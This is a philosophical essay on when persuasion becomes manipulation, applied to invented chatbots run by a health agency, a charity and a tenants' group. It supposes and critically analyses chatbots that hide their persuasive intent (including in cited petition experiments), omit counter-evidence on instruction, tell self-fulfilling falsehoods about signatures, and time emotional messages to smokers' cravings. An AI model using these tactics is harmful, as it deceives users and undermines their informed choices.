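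Lepoutre therefore has to show that the benefits of deceiving an audience can sometimes outweigh the harm. His main example is a speech that Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist and former slave, gave in Rochester, New York, in July 1852. Douglass praised the signers of the Declaration of Independence as men with whom "nothing was 'settled' that was not right", and contrasted them with his own degenerate times. But most of the Founders owned slaves, as Douglass knew, and he had earlier criticized them as pro-slavery. His audience revered the Founders, so portraying them as opponents of slavery could shame his listeners into acting.

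Lepoutre sees little wrong with "transparent" falsehoods, which deceive nobody. Protesters who chanted "Not My President" in 2017 did not expect anyone to conclude that Donald Trump had lost. The popular story of the Dunkirk evacuation exaggerates the part that civilians in small boats played, but even people who know this can take from it that the rescue needed courage and that small efforts counted. However, transparent falsehoods often don't move people enough. A slogan mostly rouses those who already agree, and people with no morally admirable heroes of their own may respond only to an improved version of the heroes they have. On Lepoutre's reading, Douglass's speech worked because listeners believed what he said about the Founders.

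Lepoutre allows a deceptive falsehood of this kind only if:

- the cause is just and weighty, and the falsehood does not vilify opponents
- the speaker plausibly could not mobilize the audience as effectively without it
- the likely benefits outweigh the costs to listeners' autonomy and to democracy
- the speaker reduces those costs, for instance by choosing a less damaging falsehood where one is available
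- other people are free to challenge the claim in public

Whether deception is justified also depends on who is deceived. Lepoutre thinks it is easiest to justify when the listeners helped cause the injustice, as slaveholders did. Deceiving bystanders is harder to justify, though those who have done nothing for the victims may owe them something. Deceiving the victims themselves is hardest to justify, because they have usually suffered enough already.

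He names two kinds of falsehood that do less damage. A self-effacing falsehood is meant to become true. Someone trying to reconcile two hostile groups might falsely tell one that the other is trustworthy, and the resulting trust might make the other group behave better. An educational falsehood leads people to a truth they would otherwise have missed. Douglass's account of the Founders was false, but it may have taught his listeners that a real commitment to liberty rules out slavery. By contrast, an organizer who tells frightened protesters that they have nothing to lose leaves them knowing less about a danger they are about to face.

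The educational defence is weaker than it looks, because an honest speaker could also have argued that liberty rules out slavery. The defence still depends on showing that honesty would have persuaded fewer people.

### Why critics reject useful falsehoods

The political theorist Eric Beerbohm thinks a democratic leader's job is to bring followers into a joint commitment. He places two constraints on this, according to *Democratic Leadership Revisited* (MacKenzie, 2025). Followers must be free to refuse, so a prison warden who makes decisions "democratically" with the inmates isn't leading them democratically. Leaders also may not deceive or otherwise manipulate people into the commitment. This second constraint would rule out the Douglass speech, at least as Lepoutre reads it.

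MacKenzie finds Beerbohm too strict about timing, because leaders often have to act before they have persuaded everyone. But MacKenzie still requires them to justify their actions and to face removal if the public rejects the justification. A leader who deceives the public can't justify the deception to them without revealing it.

Lepoutre writes that Beerbohm and Ryan Davis still allow leaders to inspire people by promoting "audacious beliefs", which are more hopeful about success than the evidence requires but still reasonable to hold. A tenants' leader could say "I think we can win this" on thin evidence, but not while believing that the campaign was lost.

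Abizadeh (2004), in *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy*, objects to the process needed to sustain false national myths that are useful only if people take them for true history. If everyone knew that speakers were saying whatever it would be useful to believe, nobody would believe them, and the myths would stop being useful. The practice therefore needs a group that knows what is going on and a public that is wrong about both the history and the process. That group may also have interests of its own, which a public that misunderstands the process is badly placed to notice.

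Abizadeh's example is the Office of Strategic Influence, which the Pentagon planned in 2002 for placing helpful stories in foreign media. After *The New York Times* reported that the office's methods might include disinformation, officials promised it would not lie. Within a week the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, announced its closure, saying the reports had made its work impossible.

Lepoutre replies that a falsehood can survive public challenge. William Lloyd Garrison, another abolitionist, attacked the Founders for tolerating slavery, but people who heard him did not necessarily give up Douglass's version, because people often keep beliefs for longer than the evidence warrants. Still, fact-checking often corrects blatant falsehoods, so a speaker who expects it has a reason to stay close to the truth. Douglass chose men who had fought for a kind of liberty, which made his claim at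 least plausible.

He adds that a falsehood told to supporters can make society as a whole more democratic. A labour organizer who exaggerates the odds of winning a strike exercises unaccountable power over the workers, but if they strike as a result, they can hold a far more powerful employer to account.

This answers Abizadeh's claim that useful myths must be shielded from criticism, but it raises another problem. The organizer gains only from listeners who fail to respond to good evidence, and counting on that failure is a strange way to respect an audience's judgement. The example of Douglass is also less decisive than Lepoutre needs. If Douglass's listeners took the praise as rhetoric, the speech supports only the use of transparent falsehoods, which hardly anyone objects to.

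### Open appeals to feeling

Fischer and Illies (2024) defend a milder kind of influence in *A Plea for a "Good" Manipulation in Democratic Mass Societies*. They think that large democracies are too divided, and people too emotional, for rational discussion alone to hold society together. They define manipulation as influence that makes an option feel pleasant or unpleasant, and so more or less likely to be chosen, while leaving the person free to resist. By this definition, Churchill manipulated the British in his wartime speeches, and a canteen manager manipulates customers by arranging the dishes so that more people pick the healthy ones. Fischer and Illies regard manipulation as neutral in itself, like other forms of power.

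They reject the programme of Edward Bernays, a founder of public relations, who wanted experts to control the masses without their knowing it. Good manipulation must serve a public interest, go no further than that interest justifies, respect the law and people's basic rights, be transparent, and do no lasting damage to the environment, social peace or democracy. It should also invite people to think about what it urges them to do. They rule out deception except to avert acute danger in an emergency, and the state should explain itself afterwards.

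Their examples are the disturbing pictures of disease on German cigarette packets and New Zealand's "Be Kind" campaign during the Covid-19 pandemic. The pictures followed a long public debate, and their purpose is obvious. Fischer and Illies concede that the pictures' effect on young people's smoking is debatable, and say that the money spent and the distress caused would be disproportionate if the pictures did not work. "Be Kind" used heart-warming stories and songs to encourage people to look after one another. The government ran it openly and combined it with education and appeals to reason.

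The plea is less provocative than its title, because much of what Fischer and Illies defend is emotional persuasion that many other philosophers would call honest. On the trickery account, for example, an accurate picture of what smoking does isn't manipulative if the fear it causes fits the facts. Fischer and Illies say democracies need good manipulation because they can't rely on argument alone, partly since some people lack the time or willingness for it. The deeper difficulty is that those people are also the least likely to accept an invitation to reflect, and without reflection their defense has no answer to the charge that good manipulation bypasses reason.

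### From a public speech to a private chat

Douglass spoke where other abolitionists could hear and answer him, and a tobacco company could watch California's advertisement. A chatbot talks to each person alone and words its message differently each time. If it tells one resident something false, the claim may never reach anyone who knows it is false. Lepoutre's argument that public challenge keeps speakers close to the truth is therefore much weaker for chatbots, because an organization that persuades people privately has less reason to expect a challenge.

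People can still save a conversation, look up a claim or ask a different AI system about it. They can also question the chatbot itself, whereas few listeners in Rochester could have questioned Douglass during his speech. But then the answers come from the persuader, so even patient replies to every objection are no substitute for a critic like Garrison, who had his own reasons to find fault with Douglass's account.

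The organization could restore some public scrutiny by publishing the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its conversations, with personal details removed. If it refused because the tactics would stop working once people knew about them, it would be in the position Abizadeh describes. The petition experiments, in which chatbots were told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade people, show how this can happen without the chatbot saying anything false about the cause. A person might learn only true facts about nuclear disarmament and still be wrong about why the chatbot was supplying them.

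Chatbots also make it harder to argue that a good cause requires manipulation. An agency with only a short advertisement may have to choose between a crude message and one that nobody notices. A chatbot can ask smokers what they believe about cigarettes, explain how marketing encouraged those beliefs, and answer their doubts. This is de-manipulation by honest means. Wilkinson's defence of substitution applies only where de-manipulation is impossible, which an agency can no longer assume.

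The arms-race argument is also weaker if someone can stop both sides. Bagg and Tranvik point out that election campaigns have no central regulator to stop an arms race. But Mraz, in *An Ethics of Campaign Advertising*, argues that the intermediaries who carry political advertising can fairly be required to help, because they have the last chance to filter it and usually profit from it. Mraz's proposals include a ban on targeted online advertising. Many persuasive chatbots also depend on intermediaries, because they use a rented model and a texting platform. A group could avoid the model company's rules by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, but it would still need someone to deliver the texts. A campaign that complains about its opponents' chatbots should therefore ask the platforms to restrict everyone's chatbots before it deploys its own.

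### The stop-smoking chatbot

The invented health agency has the strongest claim to be responding to manipulation, but its claim is weaker than California's was. Many countries now ban most tobacco advertising, and nicotine is the main reason a smoker struggles at the worst hour of the evening. Nicotine makes it much harder to act freely, but it isn't another person's attempt to control the smoker's mind. Marketing has left some smokers with false beliefs, such as the idea that "light" cigarettes are safer. The agency's chatbot can find out whether a smoker believes this and correct it with a true statement, which needs no special justification.

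The agency's message about the smoker's daughter, which its chatbot sends when cravings are worst, is more doubtful. It contains no lie, whereas the tobacco companies publicly denied for decades that smoking caused cancer. But the companies' advertisements showed everyone the same cowboy, while the chatbot tailors its message to a patient's family and cravings. Wilkinson's condition requires that the method be no worse than the opponent's, but it gives no way to rank a public lie against a truthful but intimate message. It would also let the agency go further each time a tobacco company did.

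Fischer and Illies's tests are more useful here because they don't depend on what the other side does. Helping people stop smoking is a public interest, and the agency could easily be open about its aim. Proportionality would require evidence that the message about the daughter helps more people quit than a plain reminder does, which the agency could get by sending each version to a random half of its smokers. The timing is harder to defend, because someone in the middle of a craving is poorly placed to accept an invitation to reflect. The chatbot could instead ask smokers in the morning whether they want the message, and send it at night only to those who agreed.

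### The petition chatbot

Wilkinson's argument doesn't apply well to the tenants' group. Suppose a landlords' association has been texting residents false warnings that a rent cap will get them evicted. Only the residents who received and believed those texts are in the smoker's position. The others are like the women in the breast-screening case, and the tenants' group may not know which residents were misled. The tie would also be hard to break, because people disagree about whether a rent cap would do any good, whereas nearly everyone values health. The honest remedy is also easy, because the chatbot can ask whether a resident has seen the warning and explain why it is false.

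Lepoutre's argument is more useful to the group. Tenants facing organized landlords resemble the workers facing their employer, and a large petition might give them some power. If the cause is just, Lepoutre would then ask what kind of falsehood the chatbot uses. The chatbot presents signing as the only consistent next step for anyone who agrees that rents are too high. That is false, since a person can think rents are too high and still doubt that a cap would help. The claim isn't educational, because it hides that reasonable position from the resident, and signing doesn't make it true.

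The group might do better with a self-effacing falsehood. If the chatbot told residents that most of their neighbours had signed when few had, enough of them might sign to make the claim true. Lepoutre would count that in the falsehood's favour. But politicians who took the signatures as evidence of residents' own views would still be misled after the claim became true.

The choice of audience makes the deception worse. The chatbot texts people who answered a housing survey, many of them presumably tenants, whom the group regards as the victims of high rents. Lepoutre finds it hardest to justify deceiving such victims. The claim about the neighbours is also safe from challenge only in private messages, because the landlords' association would ask to see the count if the group put it on a poster.

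## The case that every persuader is bound by the same rules

The arguments from duty and from a manipulative environment both depend on whom the organization serves and whom it is up against. A stricter view starts from the person who receives the message. If smokers, donors and residents are entitled to make up their own minds, they keep that right when the sender means well, just as a patient can refuse surgery from a well-meaning surgeon.

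*Health communication in and out of public health emergencies* (Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the double standard that this view opposes. The US Food and Drug Administration required the makers of the flu drugs Relenza and Tamiflu to say on the label that nobody had proved the drugs reduce complications. Another federal agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was free to say that the drugs reduced complications and saved lives. Its staff may sincerely have read the evidence that way, but someone with flu needs to know how strong the evidence is, whether or not the person describing it sells the drug.

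### Persuasion that looks like information

Brown (2024) suggests in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication* that health agencies have come to care more about changing behaviour than about informing people. Psychologists had listed the mistakes people make about risk, and other researchers had shown how strongly deprivation affects health. Facts alone seemed unlikely to change much, so agencies began to present them in whatever way would get people to act.

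Brown starts by arguing that persuasion is directional. A persuader wants a particular result and picks the reasons that favour it, so the listener gets a slanted picture of the evidence. Ethicists often define persuasion as influence through reasons and contrast it with manipulation, which makes it look harmless by definition. Someone who informs also has to select, because nobody can say everything, but they choose what the listener would find relevant, given the listener's own values, and aim at an accurate understanding. Informing may still include a recommendation, since most smokers would want to know that doctors advise them to stop.

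Brown's fictional Quit Smoking case shows how slanted a message can be while still giving real reasons. A health agency publishes material on the heart and lung disease that smoking causes. It asks smokers to imagine their families watching them struggle to breathe. It says how much smoking costs the health service and lists other things the money could buy, such as cheaper school meals. It adds that most people have now quit, and prints pictures of diseased lungs.

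Some readers will wrongly conclude that the savings would go to school meals. Others may feel pressure that has little to do with their own reasons for quitting, without getting a clearer idea of how large their risk is. Brown accepts that a vivid picture sometimes makes people's beliefs more accurate, by making them take seriously a danger they had dismissed. But an agency can't easily write one message that frightens each reader by the right amount, and this one seems designed to get people to quit whether or not they understand the risks.

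Not all persuasion of this kind is sneaky. A poster that shames drunk drivers is plainly trying to change behaviour, and nobody mistakes it for a balanced review. By "sneaky" Brown means persuasion that looks like information. Health material often uses neutral, mildly scientific language, much as a doctor would, while:

- leaving out how large a benefit is, often because it is small
- giving benefits and harms in different units
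- quoting a frightening total of cancer deaths, which tells readers nothing about how far screening would reduce their own risk
- sounding more certain than the evidence allows

Stating a benefit in relative terms and a harm in absolute terms can mislead badly. Brown's example is a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% and carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The 25% is relative to the patient's original risk. If 4 in 1,000 patients would otherwise have had a heart attack, the drug reduces that to 3 in 1,000. It then prevents one heart attack for every liver injury it causes, even though 25% is 250 times as large as 0.1%.

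Brown locates the wrong in breaking the norms that make communication possible. Listeners understand more than speakers spell out because they assume that speakers are cooperating. If someone answers "Are you going for a picnic?" with "It's pouring with rain", the listener assumes the reply is relevant and takes it as a no. The same assumption makes omissions misleading. When a doctor praises a device at length and mentions no drawbacks, the patient reasonably infers that there are none worth mentioning. An agency that exploits this inference relies on people assuming that it is cooperating when it isn't. If enough speakers did this, people could no longer rely on such inferences.

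Brown's objection applies less to the invented stop-smoking chatbot's most doubtful message, about a daughter growing up without a parent, than to its calm answers when a smoker asks how much longer people live if they quit. The message about the daughter is hardly sneaky, because no smoker would take it for a balanced summary. A critic needs a different argument against it, about pressure or respect. The calm answers sound like a nurse's, and they come from a service that has the smoker's medical history. The chatbot can also switch between the two approaches within one conversation, and the smoker may not notice when it stops informing and starts to push.

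### Conditions for acceptable persuasion

Many ethicists who have discussed persuasive health communication accept it, with conditions. Rossi and Yudell (2012), in *The use of persuasion in public health communication*, conclude that persuasion is sometimes a problem but not in itself. In Brown's summary, they allow it if it does not coerce or control people, and Ruth Faden allows it if it does not undermine people's understanding.

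A ban on control gives little protection against omissions. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, makes a related criticism of Faden, Beauchamp and King, who judge an influence partly by how hard it is to resist. That standard misses cases in which someone conceals a fact or an option, because people don't try to resist an influence they haven't noticed. Faden's test of understanding handles these cases better. Blumenthal-Barby thinks such a test demands too much as an account of autonomy, since people often govern their own lives on poor information. But, as Blumenthal-Barby also argues, it is worse to lack a fact because a doctor hid it than because nobody has discovered it yet.

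Oxman and colleagues set more detailed conditions. Before trying to persuade people, a health authority should be confident that the advantages of the behaviour it wants to promote outweigh the disadvantages, and that most well-informed people would agree with its reasons for persuading. It should publish those reasons and must not distort the evidence. Persuasion is easier to justify when the behaviour affects other people, as drunk driving does, and harder when the evidence is uncertain. Authorities should also involve the people affected, treat disadvantaged groups fairly and test their messages.

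These conditions bring Oxman and colleagues close to Brown's position. They call it manipulative to withhold information about a serious vaccine side effect in order to direct people's choices, even if the benefits far outweigh the harms. They also point out that informing and persuading are nearly the same when the evidence is lopsided, as it is for the measles vaccine. With breast screening, it isn't clear that the advantages outweigh the disadvantages for some women, so a leaflet meant to raise attendance differs substantially from one meant to help a woman decide.

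Oxman and colleagues and Brown still disagree about the aim. Oxman and colleagues let an authority aim for a particular behaviour if it is open about its reasons and doesn't distort the evidence. Brown wants risk communication to aim for informed decisions, even if fewer people then do the healthy thing. For smoking, where the evidence is overwhelmingly on one side, an agency may lose little by accepting Brown's stricter rule.

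### True reasons with something missing

Brown writes mainly about material for large audiences. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, examines a similar fault in conversation. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob hesitate, but she never mentions them because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate. Everything she does say is true, and she believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and argues that Anna wrongs Bob.

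A chatbot that argues only one side can easily do the same. Suppose the tenants' group knows of a sound study showing that landlords in another city rented out fewer homes after a rent cap, but thinks that city is a special case.

| Breakey's condition | The petition chatbot |
|---|---|
| The persuader aims to convince someone of a claim | The group wants residents to believe that the city needs a rent cap |
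| The persuader believes the claim is true and justified | The group does |
| The persuader knows of something true that the other person might take as important evidence against it | The study |
| The persuader deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it will mislead | The instructions tell the chatbot never to raise the study |
| The other person has no compelling reason to expect this | The first message offers to "answer your questions about rents" |

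Breakey allows persuaders to leave some things out. Someone short of time may stick to the most important points, and an author writing for thousands can't address every reader's worry. Leaving out what the other person already knows isn't manipulation either, so the stop-smoking chatbot need not remind smokers that they enjoy cigarettes. But limited time is no excuse in long or repeated conversations, and a chatbot that texts one resident for two weeks has no deadline and no other readers to consider. Breakey also counts putting the study in small print as suppression.

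Breakey's definition assumes a single persuader who knows the awkward fact and decides to hide it. In a chatbot campaign, the group may never have heard of the study, while the model learned about it in training and omits it only because its instructions call for arguments in favour of the cap. Nobody has suppressed that study in particular, but the resident is treated as Bob was, because the group ordered the model to leave out whatever evidence existed on the other side. It seems fair to hold the group responsible for that.

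According to Breakey, rational manipulation wrongs people partly because they have not consented to it. They want to base their decisions on all the evidence they would consider relevant, and the tactic would stop working if the persuader announced it. The tenants' group also treats the resident as someone whose reasoning needs managing, when it could have described the study and explained its own doubts about it. Reasoning better about housing would not give the group authority over what the resident thinks.

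Omitting the study also has practical drawbacks. A resident who has never heard the objection may drop their belief, along with any trust in the group, when a landlord tells them about the study. The group might also be wrong about the other city. Some of the residents it texts may know enough about housing to correct it, but they can't if they never hear about the study.

### A right not to be manipulated

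Breakey appeals mostly to respect. Sunstein (2022), in *Manipulation As Theft*, adds an argument from welfare that even people who care only about results could accept. People are likely to know more than outsiders do about their own lives, so a manipulator replaces an informed choice with one made by somebody who lacks critical information. Sunstein also gives the more familiar argument, which he calls Kantian, that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. He thinks that people who accept either argument should endorse a moral right not to be manipulated.

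The argument from ignorance fits the smoker well. A health agency knows what cigarettes do to lungs, but it doesn't know that a smoker's marriage is ending this week, or that smoking keeps that person from drinking. More data would reduce this ignorance but not eliminate it, since clinic records may show that someone tried to quit and failed, but not why.

This argument is weaker in the case of donors. The mosquito-net charity asks on behalf of other families, and it knows far more about their situation than the donor does. The donor still knows best what he or she can afford, but the main objection to manipulating donors has to be the Kantian one. In the petition case, the outsider doesn't know the resident's own opinion, which a signature is supposed to record.

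Sunstein does not treat the right not to be manipulated as absolute. In *Manipulation*, he accepts that manipulating a spouse or a patient to reduce a serious health risk might be good, even if manipulation is presumptively wrong. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (2025), a chapter of the same book, he also warns that a general legal right would be hard to define, and that the law should probably begin with the most egregious practices, such as hidden terms. This position is weaker than the claim that a good cause changes nothing, because a good enough result can still override the presumption. But a charity would start under the same presumption as a phone company, and its sincerity alone would not overcome it.

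### Why trusted organizations may owe more

The same rule can give charities and health agencies heavier duties than advertisers. Blumenthal-Barby compares a shopkeeper who arranges a display to draw attention to expensive goods with a government that pumps the smell of fruit through the vents of public transport to get people to eat better. The government has the better aim, but its tactic is more likely to bother people. Blumenthal-Barby explains that people expect shops to influence them this way but don't expect it of doctors or governments. Reasonable trust creates obligations, so a doctor owes patients openness and help in reaching their own decisions, which an advertiser does not owe its audience.

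Claims by trusted organizations are also hard to check. Someone who buys a bad phone finds out within days, but a donor who pays for mosquito nets never sees them, and a good reputation stops most donors from looking further. The tenants' group differs because residents can expect a campaigning group to be one-sided, but it would lose that excuse if its first text read like a follow-up to the housing survey they had answered.

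Even good arguments can become pressure when they come from someone we trust. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, discusses George Tsai's example of a father who bombards his daughter with arguments for choosing law school over graduate study in philosophy. It might be rational for her to agree, but his persistence can distort a decision that ought to be her own. McKenna sees the same problem when a doctor presses a treatment on a patient, since the doctor decides which treatments the patient can have. Smokers who get daily texts from their own clinic's chatbot might wonder whether ignoring it will affect their care.

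Blumenthal-Barby's view allows some frightening messages. It supports graphic warnings on cigarette packets, partly because they counter tobacco advertising and partly because a government can't practically discuss the pros and cons of smoking with every smoker. The second reason does not apply to chatbots, which can have that discussion with any smoker who replies.

The stricter variant seems to reward bad behaviour. If duties depend on what people expect, an agency that has misled the public for years owes them less candour than one that has always been honest. Brown accepts that sneaky persuasion is less wrong when people expect it, but thinks the difference may be small. When expectations vary, Brown thinks agencies should err towards balance, because it is worse to mislead someone who expected honesty than to be honest with someone who expected spin. Blumenthal-Barby's test also concerns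 what people can *reasonably* expect, and they can reasonably expect honesty from a health service even if it has often misled them.

### Can advocates be one-sided?

All advocacy is one-sided, so a rule against one-sidedness would silence lawyers and campaigners as well as chatbots. Breakey avoids this result through the last condition in the table. Listeners who know that they are dealing with an advocate can discount what they hear, look elsewhere or walk away. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and readers of a fundraising letter don't expect it to recommend other charities. Advocates still may not lie, but they may leave their opponents to make the opposing case.

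A tenants' chatbot that opened with "I work for the tenants' group, and I'd like you to sign" would therefore not be engaging in rational manipulation, provided residents took the message in. It would still differ from a lawyer in court, because no opponent would be there to point out what it leaves out. The group could partly make up for this by having the chatbot say that opponents expect a cap to reduce the number of homes to let, and explain why the group disagrees.

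### Can information be neutral?

Sceptics say that Brown's alternative doesn't exist, because every way of presenting a fact steers people somewhere. A surgeon can describe an operation by how many patients survive it or by how many die, and the choice can affect whether a patient agrees to it. A surgeon who gives both figures still has to decide which to give first.

Brown asks communicators to make a good-faith attempt at neutrality, but doesn't claim that perfect neutrality is possible. Judging what people value and need to know is difficult and contested, and communicators will make mistakes. Brown also accepts that informers and persuaders differ only in how neutral they are. One rough test is whether an agency would choose the same facts if it did not mind what the person decided. The surgeon who gives both figures passes, and the Quit Smoking material almost certainly fails.

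Chatbots can ask whether a smoker is more worried about cancer, money or gaining weight, which makes it easier to address that person's concerns. But they also make it easier to fake neutrality. McKenna describes an "objective style" that sets out facts and arguments plainly, as if without spin, and observes that people can use it to present a highly selective set of facts. Chatbots write fluently in that style, even when someone has instructed them to win the argument.

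### Emergencies

Even defenders of the strict view hesitate when enough is at stake. Breakey allows that rare, urgent and high-stakes circumstances might justify rational manipulation, as they might justify violating one innocent person's rights to avert a catastrophe. Brown leaves open whether emergencies justify persuasion, and thinks they are most likely to do so when third parties face large harms. Oxman and colleagues accept persuasion in a public health emergency even when the balance of benefits and harms is uncertain, but say that authorities should admit the uncertainty. Hiding the uncertainty discourages the research that would reduce it, and can damage the public's trust in the authorities.

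This kind of exception is compatible with holding everyone to the same rules. Because the danger is what justifies the act, a phone company that had to clear a building before a flood could appeal to the exception just as a charity could.

The philosopher Stephen John goes further. By McKenna's account, he holds that a climate scientist may be justified in giving policymakers a falsely precise estimate if they would ignore a more honest one as too complex. McKenna replies that this argument depends on the scale of the threat from climate change, so it doesn't extend to issues where less is at stake. False precision could also backfire, because on John's own analysis, people who reject science often suspect that scientists make claims to serve their own interests, and scientists who hide uncertainty give them grounds for that suspicion.

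Emergencies are a harder problem for the strict view when the persuader is a charity than when it is a health agency. A smoker's health is mainly the smoker's own affair, and Brown thinks that persuasion about it, particularly sneaky persuasion, is unlikely to be justified. But malaria harms third parties on a large scale, and a charity could say that it faces an emergency every night of the year. Defenders of the strict view can answer that an exception that applies every night is no longer an exception, and that the charity, unlike someone facing a flood, has time to make its case honestly. That answer is easy to accept only if honest appeals raise nearly as much money. If they raised half as much, defenders would have to admit that their view requires the charity to let more people die of malaria in order to treat donors properly.

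## The case for steering people toward goals they already hold

The arguments so far mostly leave out what the smoker, the donor or the resident already wants, which seems to matter a good deal. Texting a smoker to remind her of the quit date she set last week is different from texting a contented smoker to talk her into setting one, even if the wording is nearly the same.

A middle position builds on this difference. It holds that an organization may steer people by means other than argument, as long as the steering serves their own aims, the organization could defend it in public, and people can easily resist it. This position grew out of more than twenty years of debate about nudges, mostly those used in pensions and cafeterias.

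### Libertarian paternalism

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, call an institution paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices in a way that will leave them better off. They call it libertarian if people stay free to choose something else. An employer is both if it enrols all staff in a pension plan but lets anyone leave by ticking a box.

Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example is a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever they reach first. She could put the food that is best for them first, arrange the dishes at random, try to make everyone obese, or give people what they would have chosen anyway. The last option may be impossible, though it sounds the most respectful, because people whose choices depend on the order of the dishes may have no settled preference for her to follow. Since some food has to come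 first, Sunstein and Thaler think it may as well be the food that is best for customers.

They also describe a pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow, which asks employees to commit part of their future pay rises to savings and lets them drop out at any time. At the first company to try it, employees who joined raised their savings from 3.5% to 11.6% of their pay in a little over two years. People find it easier to give up money they have not yet received, so the scheme suits those who want to save but never get round to it. Sunstein, in *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, compares this kind of help to a GPS, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore. He distinguishes it from paternalism about ends, which would question the driver's destination.

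In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein add a condition from the philosopher John Rawls. Under this "publicity principle", a government may not adopt a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. One reason is practical, since exposure would embarrass the government, but the more important reason is respect for the citizens.

The condition is weaker than it looks. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) imagines a government that announces it will fight obesity by inserting subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into television programmes. Although the government has defended the policy in public, Thaler and Sunstein would still object because viewers couldn't detect the pictures. Bovens concludes that people must be able to notice each attempt to influence them, as well as know what kind of attempt to expect. The placement of carrots in a cafeteria meets this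 requirement because a watchful customer can see it. Bovens doesn't ask for a sign explaining the placement, because many nudges work best when people aren't thinking about them.

Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, also deny that a nudge is acceptable just because it passes Rawls's test. In later notes on the limits of nudge ethics, Hansen says that a nudge is transparent if the people it affects can work out who designed it, what the designer wants and how it is supposed to work. The chatbots in the petition experiments were instructed to hide their persuasive intent, so they would fail this standard of transparency even if people could work out who designed them and how they were supposed to work.

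### Does steering respect people's judgement?

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch made one of the best-known criticisms of nudging in a 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* They distinguish freedom, which depends on a person's options, from autonomy, which depends on how far the person controls their own deliberation. A pension default leaves people's options unchanged but pushes them toward one without giving a reason.

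Hausman and Welch think that shaping people's choices for their own good can be worse than open force. A driver who resents the seat-belt law but buckles up has still made a decision, although from a limited set of choices, while someone who brushes their teeth because of a subliminal message (supposing such messages worked) has not. Hausman and Welch call such shaping "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces people's control over their own evaluations.

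Defenders of nudging reply that some influence is inevitable, as it is for the cafeteria director. Hausman and Welch accept that shaping a choice must be permissible when nobody can avoid it, but they still distinguish between choices shaped by chance and choices somebody shaped on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a packed subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. The defence is weaker still for chatbots, because a charity doesn't have to text anyone, whereas a cafeteria has to put something at eye level.

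A better reply, from Sunstein's *The Ethics of Nudging*, is that some nudges increase autonomy by letting people save their limited time and attention for what matters most to them. A smoker whose chatbot reminds them to buy more nicotine patches can concentrate on getting through the evening without a cigarette.

Enoch argues in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even a nudge like this does some harm. His example is a man who cares deeply about keeping kosher but struggles to resist bacon. A friendly cafeteria owner moves the bacon away from eye level, and the man doesn't take it. He was free to take it, and he acted on his deepest commitments, so he had both parts of what people usually mean by autonomy. But he kept to those commitments largely because of where the owner put the bacon, not because he was in control. Enoch compares this to a skilled archer whose arrow hits the target by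 luck.

This is a modest objection, since Enoch says that autonomy comes in degrees and that some nudges are justified overall. A smoker might happily accept slightly less credit for quitting in return for several more years of life. But Enoch's argument does explain why organizations should try other methods before steering people, even toward goals those people already hold.

Wilkinson argues that a nudge manipulates only if it combines a manipulative method with an intention to control. A government that makes a pension the default, but is content for people to opt out if they have good reasons, isn't trying to control anyone. Officials who plan to regulate if the nudge fails clearly want one particular result. Wilkinson also thinks that manipulation may not be wrong at all when its target agrees to it, and admits taking eight years to join a pension scheme when a default would have meant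 joining on the first day.

This test is easy to apply to chatbots because their instructions are written down. An organization intends to control a resident if it tells its chatbot to get the resident's signature, but not if it tells the chatbot to find out whether the resident wants to sign and to treat a considered "no" as a success. If the organization does intend control, whether it manipulates the resident depends on the method it uses.

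### Building skill instead

Bovens worries that constant steering may gradually lead people to stop taking responsibility for their own welfare. He calls this infantilisation, and admits that it would be hard to measure. A successful trial of one nudge wouldn't rule it out, because the harm would come from years of nudging.

Boosting, which means improving people's ability to decide well, is meant to avoid this problem. The term comes from the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff. Enoch thinks boosting, done properly, may leave autonomy fully intact. A stop-smoking chatbot boosts its users when it lets them rehearse turning down a cigarette, as Hong Kong's does, or teaches them to recognize what sets off a craving. Smokers can keep using these skills after the texts stop, and for purposes the agency never thought of.

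But boosting takes effort, and a tired smoker at eleven at night has little energy for it. It also works better for the health agency than for the other two campaigns. A charity could teach donors to compare charities by what each pound achieves, but some would then give elsewhere. The tenants' group could teach residents how to read a housing study, but might lose signatures as a result. An organization's willingness to boost is therefore a fair sign that it cares about the aims of the people it addresses as well as its own.

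### When the benefit goes to someone else

Libertarian paternalism justifies steering people only when it benefits them, so it can justify persuasion by the hypothetical health agency but not by the mosquito-net charity. Donors may feel good about giving, but few people would accept their own benefit as a reason to nudge them into giving £10 a month.

Sunstein and Thaler saw that their methods could also steer people toward helping others, and called this "libertarian benevolence". They suggest a scheme called Give More Tomorrow, in which workers pledge part of their future pay rises to charity, and observe that automatic charitable deductions with a right to opt out would raise a great deal of money. But showing that a method raises money for others without coercion doesn't explain why the donor should accept being steered.

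Bovens's account of what nudges correct makes the gap easier to see. He distinguishes six situations, and the table adds examples from the invented campaigns.

| Bovens's situation | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The person has the goal but doesn't know how to reach it | A smoker has never heard that medication could help |
| Inertia | The person keeps putting it off | A donor leaves the form half finished |
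| Akrasia, or weakness of will | Temptation wins | A smoker lights up the day after quitting |
| Queasiness | The person avoids an unpleasant subject | A donor can't bear to read about dying children |
| Exception | The goal suits most similar people, but this person thinks it doesn't suit them | A smoker is sure that quitting would bring only misery |
| Social benefits | Others gain, perhaps at the person's expense | A resident who sees no point in a rent cap |

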